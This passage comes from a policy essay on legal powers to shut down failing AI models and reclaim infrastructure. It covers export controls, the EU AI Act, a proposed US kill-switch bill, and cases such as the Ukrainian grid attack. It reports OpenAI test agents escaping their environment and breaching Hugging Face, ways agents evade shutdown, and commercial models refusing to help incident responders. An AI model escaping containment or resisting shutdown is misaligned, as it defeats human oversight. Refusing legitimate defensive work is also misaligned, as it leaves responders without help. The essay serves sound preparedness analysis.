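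The main legal difficulty is that people use Fable 5 by sending questions to a server and do not receive a copy of it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not have that power now. The order was also unusually broad, because Lutnick applied the license requirement to every foreigner, while the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries.

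The department's best reply is probably that someone could train an imitation of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. The export rules already let foreigners in the United States receive software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

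The critics seem to be right about ordinary users. The department has a stronger case on foreign employees who handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since they do have access to the technology itself. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Because Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, the courts may never decide the question.

On 18 June four House members from both parties also asked Lutnick to identify every authority he was relying on, and whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

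On 3 August, Senators Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly sent nine requests to six senior officials in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They asked which laws the administration intended to use for such restrictions, whether it would again use export controls against foreigners inside the country, and what authority it had to press a developer to change a model by threatening such controls. Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new safety filter during the suspension, so officials may in effect have obtained a product change that the Defense Production Act probably could not have compelled.

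The senators also asked what steps the administration would take to avoid cutting off critical infrastructure operators. They gave it 30 days to reply and said that a predictable process would ultimately need a new law.

The episode is good evidence that, in an AI emergency, a cooperative company can withdraw a model from all its users within hours. It provides little evidence about shutting down a model that resists, because Fable 5 was working normally, or about the harm a shutdown does to infrastructure. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but the model had been available for only three days, so few utilities or airlines could have come to depend on it.

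Export controls would also be poorly suited to stopping a failing system at home. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Americans would have kept using both models. A license requirement controls who may receive a model, so it would not stop an agent already running on an American company's servers for American customers.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has an express power to take an AI model off the market. Under Article 93 of its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate. Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is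 higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

The procedure suits a dangerous product better than a runaway agent. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can accept binding commitments instead of a withdrawal. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can waive this in urgent cases. The power also applies to the European market, so an American developer could comply by turning away European customers while still running the model in the United States.

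The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which have yet to take effect, come closer to what a utility would need. They cover AI that serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply, and they require developers to give the people overseeing such a system a way to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. For a grid controller, this might mean leaving every switch where it is until an engineer takes over, which would make a shutdown order much safer to obey. Operators must also assign competent people to oversee the system, but someone competent to oversee an AI system may still not know how to run a grid without it.

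### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law clearly lets the government order an AI model shut down because it is malfunctioning. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change this. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. They also cite OpenAI's models, which broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in July.

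The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a US House bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), two main powers. The first is to make large AI companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. CISA would have 90 days to write the rules. A company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down altogether. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

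The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others as a service and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A utility that built its own grid software would normally meet neither test. A utility that used a large developer's model would also be exempt, but the developer would still be covered.

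Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, so it earned no revenue in 2025. Read literally, the bill's revenue test would therefore have excluded Anthropic's operation of Fable 5 during 2026, when the model was newest and least familiar. A court might read "such technology" to include a developer's earlier models, and CISA could change the definitions by rule, but it would be simpler for Congress to fix the wording.

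### What would justify an order

The Secretary's second power is to issue emergency orders after a "covered incident". The bill defines this as any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

- the AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
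- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario occurs

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. This definition is easier to apply than the one in the RAND report on loss of control because a single disobeyed instruction could be enough, without a general failure of human oversight.

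It still excludes many ordinary failures. Suppose the utility uses a covered model that forecasts demand badly, and the resulting blackouts kill nobody but cost its customers $40 million a day. This is probably not loss of control, because the model is pursuing the right goal incompetently. The Secretary could not issue an order until the damage reached $100 million, halfway through the third day. If the model had instead ignored an engineer's instruction to keep a switch closed, the Secretary could probably act immediately.

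The Secretary must also find that an incident "has occurred". Section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the President act on imminent danger, but this bill has no equivalent for emergency orders. The bill would therefore not have authorized the suspension of Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers had shown what someone might do with the model, but nobody had yet done anything on the list.

It is harder to say whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, but defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other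 structured testing", which the bill does not define. The unreleased model would also have had no outside customers or revenue. If Congress wants the law to apply to accidents like this one, it should say that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment.

### How an order would work

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so suspending one account might be enough. In the example of the 40 utilities, the developer could cut off only the failing utility.

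The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would check, by inspection if necessary. The company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider but would have to comply in the meantime. If he did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

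Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the higher rate, a company just meeting the revenue threshold would owe a year's qualifying revenue after 25 days. But the Secretary could impose a penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the threat of one would put little pressure on the company in the first few hours. A court order would probably be faster.

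The bill does less for the people who depend on the model. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and measures such as moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But it would not have to require backups, and a developer who received an order could not make a utility maintain one. The duty to notify users also arises only once the Secretary has issued the order, so control room operators might learn about the shutdown only when their software stopped working.

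The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session. House Democrats, who will control the House from January, have since elected him to their leadership, so the bill may have a better chance if it is reintroduced. The House is also considering the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill to oversee advanced AI, but members disagree about how far it should override state laws.

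### Proposals in the Senate and in Britain

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a simpler bill in the Senate that would have required AI laboratories to build a mechanism for shutting down any agent that got out of control. Another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it, according to The New York Sun. Kennedy conceded the bill was imperfect but thought Congress would otherwise do nothing.

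In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that focused on data centers rather than AI developers. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that it would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Data center operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. They would receive as much notice as possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. Before restarting, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring.

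Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it, which made it unlikely to become law in that form. The amendment has one clear advantage over H.R. 9917 if someone is running a stolen copy of a model in a British data center. The developer might be unable to stop it, but the data center's owner could switch off the servers. But closing a whole data center would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the model.

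| Power | Who receives the order | What must justify it | What it offers dependent services |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The developer | An unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the model | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The model's provider | The Commission considers the step necessary and appropriate | Nothing specific |
| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | A large company that offers the system to others | A covered incident that has already happened | Notice where practicable; CISA must consider backups when it writes its rules |
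| UK amendment (proposed) | Mainly data center operators | A catastrophic risk from an AI system | Notice to data centers; nothing specific for their customers |

### Objections to shutdown orders

Shutting down a model may not stop an agent that uses it. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which holds the agent's passwords, tools and records of what it has done. That software can often send its requests to a different model, so the agent might be working again a minute after the shutdown, using a competitor's model. Developers already redirect requests for harmless reasons. For example, when Fable 5's safety filter blocks a request, Anthropic's systems pass it to an older model.

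The government could order the company that runs the agent's software to stop it, or ask several developers to block the same accounts. If the agent then switched to another model, that model might be less capable. These measures would work better if officials knew where the software was running. H.R. 9917 would help only if the companies involved were large enough to fall under it.

Copies of the model are harder to shut down. If an agent has stolen its own weights, or if the developer has published them for anyone to download, the developer can stop only the copies on servers it controls. Stopping those is still worthwhile, because a very large model needs a lot of expensive hardware and a shutdown could remove most of the computing power available to it. But the remaining copies could still do damage.

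An owner can stop a known AI system in one building fairly easily by cutting its power and network connections. Stopping every copy in the world is much harder. In a 2025 paper on technical options for countering a rogue AI, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer considered whether governments could do it by disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the global internet, or releasing specialized programs to hunt the AI or compete with it for computers. He found none of these options dependable. The explosions would destroy much of the infrastructure they were meant to save. The internet is designed to keep working when parts of it fail, and no single government controls all of it. A program built to hunt an AI might itself get out of control.

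These difficulties do not make local orders pointless. They mean that an order is most valuable early, while one company still controls every copy.

A different objection is that the shutdown might do more harm than the AI system. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states the strongest form of this objection in its title. The danger is real for a utility or hospital that has no other way to work. Even businesses with an alternative may need time to switch to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies that lost Fable 5 to check their validation procedures and any industry rules before switching to another model. A bank or airline that skipped those checks could replace a model that had been working well with one that made new mistakes.

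Gradual measures would reduce the harm of a shutdown. The developer could slow the model down, disable one capability, or return customers to an earlier version. Spencer Fane suggests that customers require suppliers to show in advance that they can substitute another model. Someone still has to test the substitute under a realistic load, and should do so before anyone issues an order. If an agent is actively damaging the grid, officials may reasonably choose a planned blackout over an unplanned one.

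Governments could also misuse the power. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, criticized the June letter as lacking standards and linked it to contested technical facts and personality conflicts. Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside experts found unacceptably dangerous, but with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. H.R. 9917 offers some protection because it lists the permitted grounds, requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal to a court. It would be safer if it required outside experts to confirm the Secretary's findings within a few days. In particular, a hostile official could easily claim to have found that a model "hides an intention".

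Using a shutdown power unpredictably might eventually make it less effective. The five senators warned that customers who feared sudden restrictions might turn to Chinese models, many of which are cheap and easy to deploy. If a utility downloaded one and ran it on its own computers, an order to an American developer would not affect the utility. If the model then failed, no American developer could shut it down, and the government would have to deal with the utility directly.

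## Whether a state could take infrastructure back from a failing AI system

A government that had to deal with a failing utility, cloud company or airline could combine several of its powers. It might order the owner to disconnect the AI system, use priority orders to get spare parts, and seize the company if its managers resisted. The argument that this would restore human working control has five premises:

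1. *Law.* A statute covers the asset and this kind of failure.
2. *Reach.* Someone who can still carry out the order receives it.
3. *People.* The operator or the state has people able to run the asset.
4. *Machinery.* The asset works without the AI system.
5. *Time.* All of this happens soon enough to prevent most of the harm.

The plan needs all five premises to be true, so it can fail even if each one is probably true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the plan would work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real chances are not independent, because a utility that practices manual operation probably has both trained people and working hand-operated switches, while one that gave it up years ago may have neither.

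American law gives the government fairly clear authority to redirect electricity, computing and aircraft, but much less authority to make an owner disconnect an AI system after an innocent malfunction. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, found that the federal AI Action Plan left questions about authorities unanswered. Owners can switch off their own equipment without a statute, so the legal gap matters mainly when an owner hesitates.

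An owner might have good commercial reasons to hesitate. Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who examined global measures against a rogue AI, told USA Today that a company that shuts down a data center to stop one agent also stops everything else running there. It then risks lawsuits and angry customers. If the company is not liable for leaving the agent running, Vermeer said, using a kill switch might never be rational. A government order could change this, especially if it protected the company from its customers' claims. But Vermeer also thought officials would find it harder than the operator to act quickly and to be confident that a shutdown was necessary. It may therefore be better for the government to press the operator to act, and protect it from those claims, than to have officials carry out the shutdown themselves.

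### The Ukrainian grid in 2015

The best evidence that people can take back a grid comes from Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports, based on interviews with the companies' staff, that the three attacks took place within 30 minutes of one another. The US government later attributed the attacks to the Russian state.

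The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid used the power companies' own control software to open circuit breakers. At least 27 substations lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center. The hackers also locked dispatchers out of their workstations and erased computers. They disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so even a dispatcher who got back into a workstation could not close the breakers from the control room.

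Crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had electricity again within three to six hours, according to SANS. The control systems took far longer to recover, and more than two months after the attack the companies were still running "under constrained operations", NDTV reported.

Ukraine's crews did not need an emergency order to restore power. They had breakers that worked by hand and enough people who knew how to use them. Other places might not have both. SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The outage was also small compared with Ukraine's whole grid.

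The hackers do not seem to have kept reopening breakers once the crews had closed them. An AI agent that still had access might, so crews would have to disconnect the remote controls at each substation before restoring power. CISA advises companies to write plans for safely running or shutting down their equipment when the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". CISA had hackers in mind, but the advice applies equally well to a utility whose AI system has locked out its engineers.

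### Delta Air Lines in 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the computers could not stay running long enough to receive the fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

Most large American airlines were close to normal within about three days, but Delta canceled around 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting travel for about 1.3 million passengers. One of its main problems was the software that tracks pilots and flight attendants and assigns them to flights. When that software came back, it could not keep up with the backlog of changes, so Delta had trouble matching the planes and crews it had.

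Delta sued CrowdStrike, CrowdStrike replied that Delta had refused its help, and Microsoft blamed Delta's aging systems, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the scheduling software alone. The failure involved no AI and no attacker, but it is useful evidence of how long recovery can take, because the disruption lasted for days after CrowdStrike had found and withdrawn the faulty update.

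Emergency powers would have done little for Delta. A priority order could have given soldiers or doctors seats on the flights that still operated. A seizure would have put a federal official in charge but would not have cleared the backlog. The Transportation Department opened an investigation, but into how Delta had treated its passengers.

Delta lacked reliable, current information about its crews. An airline's planes can fly without its scheduling software, but the airline may not be able to operate without it. The machinery premise therefore has to cover records and office systems as well as engines and switches.

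### The breach of Hugging Face in 2026

The Hugging Face breach is the closest real case to an AI agent that spreads beyond its operator's control. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, with some safeguards turned off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other companies and researchers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to solve the tests they had been set.

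The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. SANS says the attack ran for about four days without any human directing it.

Hugging Face contained the breach on its own systems. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had closed the weakness the agents first used, removed their access, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected passwords and keys. It had also hired outside specialists and reported the breach to law enforcement. According to SANS, it eventually rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell harmless test code from malicious programs.

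OpenAI contained the agents at the source, but it took longer. On 19 July it received an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems, and on 20 July it connected that activity to Hugging Face and took its first containment measures. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but they then found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July. OpenAI was cooperative and had full control of its own buildings, yet it needed nine days from its first containment measures to find and stop the last running version.

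The accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face mention no emergency order, and there is no sign that the government used one. In Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. Kratsios's office would direct the use of the communications war powers if the President invoked them.

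Officials would have struggled to issue an order to OpenAI in time, because nobody had connected its agents with the breach until 20 July. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it did not know which model was behind the attack. For about a week, officials could have ordered Hugging Face to disconnect its systems, but they would not have known which developer could stop the agents. The premise about reach was false for that week, even though OpenAI could have obeyed an order at any moment.

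OpenAI also had earlier chances to act. People who could stop the agents were in place when a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but they did not yet understand what they were seeing. The staff on duty traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a related outage, they took a compromised system offline and began repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents found another way out a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

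Hugging Face also had trouble with its tools. Its staff used AI models to work through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days, but the commercial models they tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. The five senators who questioned the Fable 5 suspension raised this episode in their letter to the administration, published by Senator Schiff's office. A shutdown order that covered several models at once could cause a similar problem by taking away the ones that engineers were using to make repairs.

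The breach shows that two private companies can contain a spreading AI agent within days or weeks if both want to. It is weaker evidence that they could contain an agent trying to keep what it has taken, because these agents were trying to complete a test rather than keep control of Hugging Face's machines.

### A grid control room

The table below gives the strongest order the US government could issue in each of the four kinds of failure, using the utility from the earlier example. It assumes that the failure has caused a serious shortage of electricity, which is a condition for using section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act.

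| Failure | Strongest available order | What it changes | What stays under the failing software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system stops | Section 202(c) order for power from other plants and neighboring utilities | How much electricity reaches the utility | Nothing, because engineers now run the grid by hand | Reallocating; the utility's staff do the reclaiming |
| It gives wrong outputs, but staff can override it | Section 202(c) order to run certain plants at fixed levels | Those plants stop following the AI system's forecasts | Any settings whose errors nobody has noticed | Reclaiming, for those plants only |
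| Staff cannot get in, or cannot run the grid without it | Section 202(c) order for outside power, with no clear authority to order the AI system disconnected | How much electricity reaches the utility | The remote switches, until crews reach them | Reallocating, unless crews can work the switches by hand |
| An agent acts against the utility and spreads | Section 215A order to disconnect it, if the President finds a malicious act | All the affected utilities have to cut it off | Equipment that nobody knows it has reached | Stopping; then reclaiming, if crews can run the grid by hand |

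Wrong outputs can be dangerous because staff may not notice them, even though they look like the easiest failure to fix. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning its operators. The operators could still control their network and could have cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, but they did not realize how many lines they were losing. About two hours after the software failed, a blackout hit about 50 million people across parts of the United States and Canada. The federal government had no time to issue an order and would not have known that one was needed.

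If the AI system locks out the engineers, retaking the grid depends largely on how many people the utility can send to its substations. Suppose it has 120 substations and 150 people qualified to operate them. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and the utility could staff 35 substations. With 60-hour weeks it could staff 53, and with another 100 people from neighboring utilities working the same hours, it could staff 89. It would still have to leave the other 31 unattended or have crews drive between them.

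This might be enough, because many substations need little attention once someone has set the switches. The utility could start with those that serve hospitals, water plants and the air base. But the government can do little to add qualified people that week, since it cannot order individual engineers to come to work.

### A cloud region

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a company runs together, like the three in the earlier example. Failed servers are easier to replace with clean ones than substations are to replace, but a cloud region has no real equivalent of working a switch by hand. A few engineers cannot manually assign thousands of customers' programs to tens of thousands of servers, so they need other software to do it and have to trust that software.

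| Failure | Strongest available order | What it changes | What stays under the failing software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system stops | Priority order for servers in healthy data centers | Which customers get those servers | Nothing, but the failed servers sit idle | Reallocating |
| It gives wrong outputs, but staff can override it | Priority order for essential customers | Staff place those customers' programs first | The placement of everyone else's programs | Reallocating; staff reclaim whatever they override |
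| Staff cannot get in, or cannot run the servers without it | Priority orders for servers elsewhere and for replacement equipment | Customers with usable backups can move | The locked servers, and any data stored only on them | Reallocating, until engineers rebuild the site |
| An agent acts against the company and spreads | In a threat of war, an order to close the network cables; otherwise a court warrant, if investigators suspect a crime | Closing the cables keeps the agent inside; a warrant lets the FBI remove copies it can find | The servers inside a closed site, and any copies elsewhere | Stopping the spread |

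In the last case, Australia's Signals Directorate could probably work on the servers itself once the agent had reached other companies' machines.

Engineers can reclaim a data center by erasing the servers and installing clean software, as Hugging Face did with part of its infrastructure. This takes time and requires physical access and clean copies of the software. Maersk reinstalled about 400 servers a day after the 2017 malware attack. At that rate, reinstalling the failed data center's 10,000 servers would take 25 days. A cloud company should be much faster if its installation tools are clean, because it normally installs software on thousands of machines at once. If the AI agent also managed those tools, the engineers would have to rebuild them first.

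Seizing the company would probably add nothing unless its managers refused to erase the servers, perhaps because customers without backups would lose their data for good.

### An airline

The airline in the earlier example could ground its planes safely, as airlines did in 2001, but without its AI scheduling and flight-planning software it would struggle to get most of them back into service.

| Failure | Strongest available order | What it changes | What stays under the failing software | Result |
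|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system stops | Activation of the aircraft the airline has pledged to the military | Military flights get the crews that dispatchers can schedule by hand | Nothing, but most other flights wait | Reallocating |
| It gives wrong outputs, but staff can override it | Order grounding the airline's flights | No plane leaves until dispatchers have checked its flight plan | Any plans they have not yet checked | Stopping; dispatchers reclaim the flights they check |
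| Staff cannot get in, or cannot schedule without it | Activation of aircraft that other airlines have pledged | Military passengers and cargo move to airlines that still work | The first airline's crew and maintenance records | Reallocating |
| An agent spreads through a supplier that several airlines share | Order grounding all of them | Planes land and stay on the ground | The airlines' scheduling, booking and maintenance systems | Stopping |

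Officials would need a reliable list of rested crews and airworthy aircraft whether the military activated the airline's planes or the government took over the whole company in wartime.

Delta's experience suggests that an airline in this position should first shrink its schedule to a size that people can manage. Suppose 50 schedulers can each assign crews to four flights an hour by telephone. Working 12-hour shifts, with half of them on duty at any time, they could handle 2,400 flights a day if they had complete records and nothing went wrong. If they had to call six people to find a crew for each flight, they might manage only 600. An order to give priority to medical supplies and troops would help them choose which 600 to keep.

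### Restoring the service without the asset

The best reply to these doubts is that a government can often restore the service an asset provided without taking back the asset itself. It could use priority orders to buy engineers' services and spare parts, and to move essential work to uncompromised computers, while the failed data center stayed disconnected for months.

The Ukrainian companies restored electricity this way while their control systems were still unusable. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities prepare to do the same. A utility could keep spare parts, agree to borrow staff and equipment from other utilities, and learn to run its network as separate islands that it can restore one at a time. The air base could then have power again long before engineers had cleaned the systems in the main control room.

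This seems right when the fault affects one company or a few. How far it holds depends on how much unaffected capacity remains. Suppose a region has 100,000 servers and essential services need 20,000 of them. If priority orders work perfectly and any server can do any job, the government can protect every essential service until the fault has disabled 80,000 servers. If it disables 90,000, half of the essential work has to stop however officials write the orders. Real systems would reach the limit sooner, because not all of hospitals' programs and data can move to just any free server.

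A fault that many companies share can use up this margin quickly. The CrowdStrike failure was a mild example. It affected less than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers, and some airlines, including Southwest and Alaska, were almost unaffected because they did not depend on the faulty software in the same way. Passengers and freight could move to those airlines as long as they had room.

The 40 utilities all use the same AI model, so an update could make it fail at all of them on the same day. No neighbor would then have spare crews to lend. All 40 would want help from the developer's engineers, and if each had a rated order for it, the ratings would no longer put any of them ahead of the others. The clean capacity that the reply relies on would not exist.

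An allocation could still reduce the harm. Suppose 40 utilities need repair, and the developer has ten teams that each take three days to fix one, so the work takes 12 days. The ten largest utilities serve 60 percent of the customers, and the other 30 share the rest evenly. The average customer waits 5.4 days if the teams start with the largest utilities, and 9.6 days if they leave them until last. Officials can therefore cut the average wait by up to 4.2 days by choosing the order well, although the last utilities to be fixed still wait 12 days.

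The wait may be bearable if each utility can run by hand in the meantime or return to an earlier version of the software without the fault. Otherwise the government can only decide whose power to restore first. When many utilities share a fault, the reply about restoring function therefore depends on the premises about people and machinery that it had seemed to avoid.

The reply is also weaker if the agent is still spreading, because it may spread to the clean servers too. Officials would have to stop the agent while they moved the services, and many of the same engineers would be doing both jobs.

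### RAND's recommendations for loss-of-control emergencies

All of these cases depend on preparation. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have written a lot about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do once it has happened. The RAND report by Somani and colleagues is one of the few works that address this, with recommendations on detection, escalation and containment. The table shows which of the five premises each recommendation would strengthen.

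| RAND's recommendation | Premise it would strengthen | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it | Law and time | Legislators could build the criteria into emergency powers, and officials could apply them sooner |
| Develop standard, reliable tests for detecting it | Time | Companies might notice trouble before the system had spread |
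| Share information, including about who has large amounts of computing power | Reach | Officials could find out whose servers an agent was using |
| Consider mandatory incident reporting, and protect employees who report risks | Reach and time | The government could learn of a problem before the company chose to disclose it |
| Write escalation procedures and practice them regularly | People and time | Staff would know when to stop a system and who could authorize it |
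| Coordinate across industries and countries | Reach | Authorities abroad could act on copies outside the first country's control |
| Prepare fast, flexible containment measures and do more research on them | Reach and time | The person who received an order would have a method that worked |
| Protect model weights and algorithms from theft | Reach | The developer would be more likely to control every copy |
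| Improve safety research, safety cases and safety culture | None directly | Failures might happen less often |

A safety case, in the last row, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The Hugging Face breach makes the recommendations on escalation and reporting look especially worthwhile. With a clearer procedure, OpenAI's staff might have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Mandatory reports of the alert or the July outage might have helped officials work out where to look once Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The government had not filled this gap by September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's new plan for overseeing the most powerful models did not include a process for public incident reporting. Confidential reports to the government could serve much of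 the same purpose in an emergency, although other companies would also need a warning.

None of RAND's main recommendations would do much to make the machinery premise true, understandably, since most are for AI developers and governments. A government could follow all of them and still find that its utilities could not run without the AI system it had just contained.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements on AI so that decision-makers don't have to negotiate from scratch in a crisis. Governments could also draft emergency orders in advance. For example, the Energy Department could draft an order for a utility whose AI system had failed, work out with the industry what it should require, and leave only the names and dates blank.

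RAND has also run four sessions of an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI emergency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). This kind of exercise can show whether officials would agree on an order, but not whether a utility's engineers could carry it out.

Much of the remaining preparation is up to companies. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time, partly because private firms do most of the work on it. For a utility, the most useful step may be to switch off its AI system for a few hours on a mild spring day, with extra staff on hand, and see how much of the grid they can run without it. If the trial went well, the utility could repeat it on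 a winter evening, when demand is high and mistakes do more harm. SANS and E-ISAC already advise utilities to rehearse cutting off remote access and to involve the people who operate the grid in planning its recovery.
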